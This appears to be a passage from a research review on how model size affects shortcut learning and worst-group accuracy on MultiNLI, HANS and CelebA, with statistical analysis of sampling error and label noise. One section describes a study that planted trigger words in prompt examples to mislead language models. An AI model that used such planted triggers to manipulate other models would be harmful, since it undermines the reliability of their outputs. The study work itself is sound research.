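Their conclusion fits some other shortcuts much better. One HANS test checks whether a model assumes that a sentence entails every clause inside it. For example, "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not entail "The student waited." On non-entailed pairs of this kind, zero-shot accuracy fell from 40.1% with the smaller Llama 3 model to 11.1% with the larger one.

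Much of the loss in the negation test may not be due to negation. The filler without a negation lowered the larger Llama 3 model's score by 10.8 points, nearly three quarters of the drop from the negated phrase. The gap between the two tests was wider for GPT-4, at 13 points. GPT-4 also predicted "contradiction" more often after the negation was added, which is better evidence that it used the cue.

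A careful reader might call a hypothesis neutral if the added phrase states a fact about colours that the premise never mentions. One of the phrases, "and history never change", is not even a logical truth. Because the test adds a phrase to every hypothesis, it also doesn't reproduce MultiNLI's six groups, in which negation words occur naturally.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4. When the prompt also included worked examples, the accuracy it lost from the negated phrase fell from 31 points to 16. For the larger Llama 3 model, reasoning without examples raised accuracy on both versions of the test, but the loss grew from 15 points to 17. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

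### Changing the premise instead

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, avoided irrelevant phrases by having a language model, GPT-5 mini, make a small change to the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. A hypothesis with "nobody" then appeared once as a contradiction and once as an entailment, so a model couldn't predict the label from that word alone.

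The sentences came from SNLI, where the cue is very strong. All 1,784 training hypotheses containing "nobody is" were contradictions. Román Jaimes counted a pair of examples as correct only if the classifier got both right. After further training on such pairs, the score of ELECTRA-Small, a relative of BERT, rose from 63.5% to 81.0% on this measure, while its ordinary accuracy fell by about one point.

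This study also measured reliance on negation and other cues, and it covered only one small model. The same design would suit a comparison of large language models because it leaves the hypothesis as the crowd worker wrote it.

### Shortcuts learned from the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in prompts for judging whether a review was positive or whether a post was offensive. Each prompt had four solved examples. They added a trigger, either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label, then added the same trigger to test items with a different label.

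The table gives the average accuracy over four datasets for OPT, a family of open models from Meta, calculated from their results.

| OPT model | No shortcut | Word planted | Sentence planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

Tang and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy. With the planted word, this trend comes mostly from the largest model, which lost 19 points while the others lost between 5 and 9. With the planted sentence, all four lost about 30 points, and the largest was still slightly more accurate than the smallest.

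They also report that the planted word lowered GPT-2 Large's accuracy far more than the smallest GPT-2's. But the smallest model hadn't learned these two-way tasks from the prompt. Its accuracy was about 50% before they planted the word, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

A larger model may be better at learning from examples, including patterns the developer did not intend. One example containing the trigger, out of eight, was enough to mislead the models. This matters for MultiNLI because a random prompt could easily include one contradiction with "never" and no entailment with that word. However, Tang and colleagues did not test negation or sentence pairs.

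The trend may not extend to stronger models. *DecodingTrust* (2023) planted grammatical cues in natural language inference examples and found that GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4, although one cue completely determined GPT-4's answers. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison is better evidence about model generations than about size.

*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) compared prompting with fine-tuning. A GPT-3 model prompted with 16 random examples from MultiNLI had an accuracy of 77.6% on MultiNLI and 75.3% on HANS, a gap of 2.3 points. The gap was 14.8 points for fine-tuned BERT Large and 12.0 points for fine-tuned RoBERTa Large.

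GPT-3's small gap partly reflects its lower accuracy on MultiNLI. RoBERTa Large was still slightly more accurate on HANS. GPT-3's HANS average also hides large differences between types of sentence:

| How the hypothesis reuses the premise | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| A complete clause from the premise | 87.2% | 42.2% |

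For the last two types, GPT-3 usually labelled entailment correctly but often predicted it for examples without entailment. It therefore avoided one form of the overlap shortcut but still relied on two others.

Si and colleagues compared GPT-3 models of different sizes only on PAWS, which tests whether two questions with the same words mean the same thing. With 16 examples, accuracy was 32.1% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 42.4% for one with 175 billion. A newer GPT-3 model, code-davinci-002, reached 73.7%, so changing the model raised accuracy more than the 26-fold increase in size did.

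With only four examples, code-davinci-002 scored even higher on PAWS (80.5%) but lower on ordinary question pairs. The additional examples came from the ordinary dataset, where word overlap is a useful cue. The model may have learned the shortcut from them along with the task, but this was a single comparison.

### Understanding negation

Early work found that larger language models were generally no better at understanding negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters on several sets of negated sentence pairs, including one made from MultiNLI. In zero-shot use, size had almost no effect, and the largest model was often worse than smaller ones. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes similar results on other tasks.

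Training can matter more than size here too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that in the GPT-Neo study and its tests of other GPT models, only training to follow instructions eased the problem. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), further pretraining focused on negation brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 73% on NeQA, a test of negated questions, compared with a previous best of 71%. BERT Large reached 83% on the same test, while RoBERTa Large, usually the stronger model, reached 51%.

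In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of six open models, including Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked to which of two possible next words each model gave the higher probability.

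The models were right on 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation but only 45% to 58% of those with one. Adding the negation still shifted the model's preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often by too little to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Attention in the later layers made the model more likely to produce words that often occur near the negated word, such as "bird" after "an animal that cannot fly". When they switched off attention in those layers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. Pretraining checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2, suggest that it developed this tendency early in training.

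*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) gives further evidence that models represent negation internally. In six open multilingual models, a pattern of activity taken from sentences in one language could add or remove negation in another language.

These findings concern a different mistake from the one behind MultiNLI's worst group. The models that Zhou and colleagues studied gave "not" too little weight, while a classifier that relies on the MultiNLI cue gives "never" too much. A larger model that is more sensitive to negation may understand more sentences correctly, but it may also have a stronger cue to misuse. Error on the six groups therefore has to be measured directly, whether or not understanding of negation improves with size.

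### MultiNLI in the pretraining data

MultiNLI has been public since 2017, so a model trained on large amounts of web text may have seen it. Having read the document a premise came from does not reveal the label of a test pair, but a model that saw complete test pairs with their labels could remember the answers. Larger models are better at memorising, as Si and colleagues point out, so worst-group accuracy could then rise with size even if larger models relied on negation just as much.

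Labelled training pairs could have the opposite effect, because a model learns the link between negation and contradiction from them along with the task. A model trained on many of these pairs would not be truly zero-shot, and its errors might resemble those of a fine-tuned model.

Madaan and colleagues tested for this kind of contamination in the two models they had trained from scratch. For each test pair, they measured how much of the text belonged to a run of eight tokens that also appeared in the pretraining data. They then compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the pairs below a chosen level of overlap:

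$$\text{estimated gain} = A_{\text{all pairs}} - A_{\text{clean pairs}}$$

On MultiNLI, the gain was close to zero. Many pairs did overlap with the pretraining data, probably because their premises came from public documents.

This is reassuring about overall accuracy, but less so about the worst group. The smaller of the two models never scored above chance on MultiNLI, so contamination can hardly have inflated its score, and almost all the evidence comes from the larger one. Even if contamination had raised that model's accuracy on entailments with a negation word by 50 points, its overall accuracy would have risen by less than 0.4 points. The test also does not cover MultiNLI pairs that developers of other models may have used when later training them to follow instructions.

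The six-group version of the benchmark is especially prone to this last problem. Sagawa and colleagues redivided the data in 2019, so about 95% of the pairs in its test set come from the official training set. A developer who used that training set for instruction training would have trained on nearly the whole six-group test set, including its labels. The official development pairs or newly written pairs would be a safer test for a large language model.

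## How well the two benchmarks can measure a trend with size

Most conclusions about CelebA depend on how models classify 180 test photographs of blond men. MultiNLI's worst group usually has about 900 or 1,100 sentence pairs. With groups this small, chance alone can move the measured error by several points, and wrong labels can distort it further.

### Sampling error

A model's accuracy on a sample of blond men differs by chance from its accuracy on blond men in general. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference. If p is the accuracy and n the number of test images, it is

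$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ERM on CelebA, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The formula gives the same result for 86 correct answers out of 180:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.478 \times 0.522}{180}} \approx 0.037$$

A comparison of two model sizes is noisier, because both accuracies vary. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5.3 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a larger one only 5% of the time. At this level of accuracy, the threshold is 10.3 points, or about 19 photographs.

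The table applies this test to some of the size comparisons in earlier sections. It assumes 180 test images for CelebA and, for MultiNLI, the 886 entailments with a negation word.

| Comparison | Worst-group accuracy | Difference in points | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, upweighted ResNet, narrowest and widest | 74.4%, below 40% | Over 34 | 10 |
| CelebA, ERM, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 | 57.6%, 47.4% | 10.2 | 10.3 |
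| CelebA, refitted final layer, ResNet-50 and large ConvNeXt | 89.4%, 92.2% | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| MultiNLI, BERT Small and Medium | 47.4%, 55.5% | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| MultiNLI, BERT Base and Large | 66.1%, 70.6% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| MultiNLI, DeBERTa Base and Large | 80.4%, 81.2% | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Chance cannot explain why wider models did worse under upweighting or the steep rise among the small BERT models, but it could explain the ConvNeXt's lead after refitting and the difference between the two DeBERTa models.

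These thresholds are too strict when researchers test both models on the same images, as they nearly always do. Some photographs are easy for every model and some are hard for every model. They affect both accuracies equally, so they cancel out of the difference. Only the photographs on which the models disagree matter. If the larger model alone is right on b of them and the smaller model alone is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. For two equally good models, its standard error is

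$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

If two models each classify half of the 180 blond men correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 90, which again gives a threshold of 10.3 points. The threshold falls to 6.5 points if they disagree on only 36, and to 4.6 if they disagree on 18. The drop from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 would exceed the threshold if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 88 blond men, which is likely. Readers can't check this from the two accuracies without each model's prediction for every image.

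Training runs of the same network also give different results, which adds noise beyond the sampling error. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM accuracy on CelebA varied by 3.7 points between runs. Averaging over several runs reduces this variation but not the sampling error, because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs.

The formula also treats the photographs as unrelated, but CelebA has about 20 per person, and the official split keeps them together. Wu and colleagues even found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset. The 180 photographs may therefore show far fewer than 180 men, and a model that fails on one photograph of a man will often fail on the others. Suppose they showed 60 men three times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results for the same man. They would then carry as much information as

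$$\frac{180}{1 + (3 - 1) \times 0.5} = 90$$

unrelated photographs, and the standard error at 47.8% accuracy would rise from 3.7 to 5.3 points.

A researcher could run a larger test by training each model several times, holding out different people each time, until every blond man in CelebA had served as a test case. This would provide 1,749 test photographs of blond men. Detecting a three-point difference between two models that disagree on 20% of the group takes about 850 unrelated photographs.

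### Why the maximum overstates the error

Worst-group error is the highest of several noisy rates. Chance raises the measured error of some groups and lowers that of others, and the maximum tends to pick a group whose error chance has raised. If two groups have the same true error ε, and their measured errors have standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the higher of the two measurements is on average

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\pi}}$$

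If the true error were 34% for both the entailed and the neutral pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI, the measured worst-group error would be about 0.8 points too high on average. This bias is close to zero for ERM on CelebA, because the error on blond men is so much higher than on the other groups that chance cannot change which group is worst. If a better method had the same true error of 9% on blond men and blond women, the bias would be about 0.9 points. So a larger model that evens out the groups will look slightly worse than it is.

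### Wrong and doubtful labels in CelebA

Several studies have found many wrong labels in CelebA. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that at least a third of the images have at least one wrong label. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates from a subset of the dataset that 15% of the images, or about 30,000, are mislabelled.

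These figures are weak evidence about the hair-colour labels, because an image counts if any one of its forty labels is wrong. If each label were wrong only 1% of the time, a third of the images would contain a mistake, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33.

Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from two annotators who independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images. The annotators disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about gender on 23. Wu and colleagues also compared the published labels of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. In 112 pairs, only one copy was labelled "blond", so 7% of the 1,606 images labelled "blond" in these pairs had a copy with the opposite label. Some copies differ in brightness, which may explain part of the disagreement.

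They then audited the published labels, but only for attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. Agreement on blond hair was lower, so the audit gives no error rate for that label, either overall or for blond men.

Even a low rate of labelling errors could matter for such a small group. The training set has 66,874 men labelled "not blond" and 1,387 labelled "blond". If the labelling company had mistakenly called just 0.2% of the non-blond men blond, about 130 of the "blond men", nearly one in ten, would have some other hair colour. A model that identified their hair colour correctly would be marked wrong on these images, and a larger model could do better on them only by learning the company's mistakes.

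Mistakes about gender have the opposite effect. A blond woman whom the company labelled male is counted among the "blond men", and a model can easily recognise her as blond, so she makes worst-group accuracy look better. Wu and colleagues judged the label "male" to be wrong on 4.2% of the images that had it. If that rate held throughout the training set, and the mislabelled women were blond as often as other women, they would make up about half of the "blond men". The duplicate pairs suggest far fewer, since the gender labels conflicted in only 12 of them, although the company may have repeated some mistakes on both copies.

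The best results limit how much of the error can come from hair labels that no model can match. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, a large ConvNeXt with a refitted final layer agreed with the labels of about 166 of the 180 blond men, so at most about 14 labels can be impossible to match. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model with 47.8% accuracy got 94 of these images wrong, so most of its errors were real failures. But for the best models, wrong labels could account for all the remaining errors, and a larger model that recognised hair colour better might show no gain.

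Borderline hair colours do not seem to explain most of ERM's errors either. When Jones and colleagues let a classifier decline to answer at low confidence, its accuracy on the blond men it still classified fell. It should have risen if the classifier had mostly failed on men with doubtful hair colour. The fall means the classifier tended to be more confident when it was wrong about a blond man than when it was right. Either reliance on gender or some clearly wrong labels would produce this pattern.

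Label errors can reverse a comparison between model sizes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports that ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 on ImageNet with corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled test images rises by 6%. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with corrected labels for CelebA's blond men.

### Disagreement in MultiNLI

Inference labels can be doubtful too, because people disagree about what follows from a sentence. Judging by the dataset sizes, Sagawa and colleagues removed 353 pairs without a majority label, or 1.8% of the official development set. But most pairs in the six-group version have only their writer's label, and nobody knows how often other readers would reject it.

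Jones and colleagues found signs of mislabelling in the rare cases where a group DRO model became less accurate as its confidence rose. They read the model's 20 most confident examples in the two affected groups and judged 17 of the labels to be wrong. The examples were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of wrong labels in the groups as a whole.

The same study also tested an ordinary BERT model on only the half of the test set where it was most confident. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% on the worst. Some of the remaining disagreements with the labels in the worst group may be labelling mistakes, and others may come from the negation cue.

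### Two causes of error on blond men

CelebA is supposed to measure reliance on gender, but blond men also belong to the rarer class. The number of non-blond men for every blond man in the training set is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{not blond} \mid \text{man})}{P(\text{blond} \mid \text{man})} = \frac{P(\text{not blond})}{P(\text{blond})} \times \frac{P(\text{man} \mid \text{not blond})}{P(\text{man} \mid \text{blond})}$$

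$$48.2 \approx 5.7 \times 8.4$$

The factor of 5.7 is the class imbalance, which makes a model less likely to label anyone blond. Gender adds the factor of 8.4. On a logarithmic scale, class imbalance accounts for 45% of the total. Worst-group error can therefore change because the general bias against "blond" changes, even if the model relies on gender as much as before.

When Hooker and colleagues removed 95% of a network's weights, worst-group error rose, but the gap in error between blond men and blond women shrank from about 44 points to 41. A researcher who reported only worst-group error could mistake the rise for stronger reliance on gender.

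MultiNLI does not have this problem, because its classes are equal in size. Among training pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word, contradictions outnumber neutral pairs by 5.6 to 1, and this imbalance is due entirely to the negation word.

### A worst group that can change

A different weakness of MultiNLI is that the worst group can change from one model to another. For ordinary models it tends to be the neutral pairs with a negation word, according to Jones and colleagues. But Sagawa and colleagues give a standard error of 1.6 points for ERM, which is what the 886 entailments with a negation word would produce, while the 1,148 neutral pairs would produce 1.4. Either the entailments were the worst group for their model, or they used the size of the smallest group to calculate every standard error.

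If the worst group changes with model size, the trend combines results from different groups. Suppose a small model has an error of 45% on the entailments and 40% on the neutral pairs, and a larger model has 30% and 38%. Worst-group error falls by seven points, from 45% to 38%, although error fell by 15 points on the entailments and two points on the neutral pairs.

The MultiNLI benchmark's list of four negation words omits "not". If a larger model stopped relying on the listed words but still relied on "not", its worst-group error would improve much more than its handling of negation in general.

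### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether such benchmarks can show which training methods work best. They set three requirements:

- **ERM Failure:** ordinary training must produce clearly different accuracies for different groups.
- **Discriminative Power:** different training methods must produce different worst-group accuracies.
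- **Convergent Validity:** the benchmark must agree most closely with benchmarks on which the spurious attribute causes a similar amount of difficulty.

For the third requirement, they measured this difficulty by comparing a model trained with upweighted groups to an ERM model:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{upweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

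K is high if upweighting makes the worst group's correct labels much more probable. The first two requirements use standard deviations, in percentage points. The third uses the rate at which agreement between benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty from the spurious attribute (K) | 2.39 | 1.32 | −0.15 |
| ERM Failure | 23.6 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
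| Discriminative Power | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| Convergent Validity | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

CelebA meets all three requirements. MultiNLI meets only the first two, and Bell and colleagues conclude that it is not a valid test of methods against spurious correlations. They don't blame its creators, who designed it for a different purpose.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests. Upweighting had already failed on MultiNLI in 2019, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points. A negative K may therefore reflect a poor choice of method as well as a weak cue. Bell and colleagues found that K hardly changed across their benchmarks when they replaced upweighting with group DRO. But they say that K values from BERT and ResNet models are not comparable, and most of the other benchmarks consist of images, so few were suitable for testing agreement with MultiNLI.

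Agreement was weak even among image benchmarks. Using published results for 22 training methods, Bell and colleagues found that worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in different settings, were negatively correlated. Deep feature reweighting, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

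These tests compared training methods on a ResNet-50 or BERT Base, so they don't show whether a benchmark ranks model sizes correctly. The trend with size also differs between benchmarks, as Pham and colleagues found for Waterbirds and CelebA, and averaging the trends would hide this.

Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds. Its gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators, which they say reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender nonconforming people. They believe researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark.

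### How much room is left

The table compares ERM with two strong methods from 2025, all using a ResNet-50 for CelebA and BERT Base for MultiNLI. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use no group labels. They retrain the final layer on class-balanced data and weight each misclassified example by how uncertain the network is about it. SCER, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, uses group labels. It minimises the worst group's loss and discourages the final layer from using features that differ between groups of the same class.

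| Worst-group accuracy (average in brackets) | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, as listed in the SCER paper | 62.6% (95.1%) | 66.8% (80.9%) |
| Ye, Zheng and Zhang, no group labels | 84.4% (92.3%) | 74.5% (80.6%) |
| SCER, group labels | 91.4% (92.7%) | 76.8% (80.4%) |

With group labels, the worst group in CelebA is now only 1.3 points below the average, so little can be gained without raising accuracy on every group. Progress since 2019 has also been small. Group DRO reached 88.9% on CelebA that year, and the 2.5 points gained since then amount to four or five more photographs classified correctly. On MultiNLI, SCER is slightly below the 77.7% that group DRO reached in 2019.

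The SCER paper reports 91.4% ± 0.1 on CelebA, where the ± 0.1 presumably describes variation between training runs. The sampling error from the 180 photographs is about twenty times as large, at 2.1 points. That is too few photographs to detect a modest benefit from size in models this accurate. A benefit would be much easier to detect with ERM or methods that don't use group labels.

### Choosing which model to report

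Researchers usually train a model with many settings, check it after each epoch and report the version that does best on the validation set. How they define "best" has a large effect on CelebA results. Ye, Zheng and Zhang describe choosing by average accuracy, worst-class accuracy or worst-group accuracy. Only the last needs group labels, so a method that trains without them may still need them to choose which version to report.

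Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with ERM and measured a worst-group accuracy of 25.0% after a single epoch and 47.8% with the best settings they tried. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with a wider search. Tuning and selection can therefore change the result by more than 50 points with no change in model size. Worst-group accuracy for BERT Base trained with ERM on MultiNLI varies much less, from about 62% to 68%.

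Group labels for validation seem to matter less on MultiNLI. Ye, Zheng and Zhang list results for an earlier method, BAM, which reached 71.2% when its developers selected models with group labels and 70.8% when they did not. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

Worst-class accuracy is a practical substitute on CelebA, but accuracy on blond men barely affects it. They make up 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set, so a ten-point gain in their accuracy raises accuracy on the blond class by only 0.6 points. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy probably works because it favours models that are less biased against predicting "blond" in general, which raises accuracy for blond people of both sexes.

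Selecting settings by worst-group accuracy is also unreliable, because the 182 validation images are as noisy as the 180 test images. Bell and colleagues followed the common procedure of trying 16 random settings for each method. If all 16 had a true accuracy of 50% and made unrelated mistakes, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 6.5 points better than it was, and that gain would not carry over to the test set. A researcher who tries more settings for small models, because they are cheaper to train, also has a better chance of finding a setting that really is good for them. Large models may then look worse only because fewer settings were tried.
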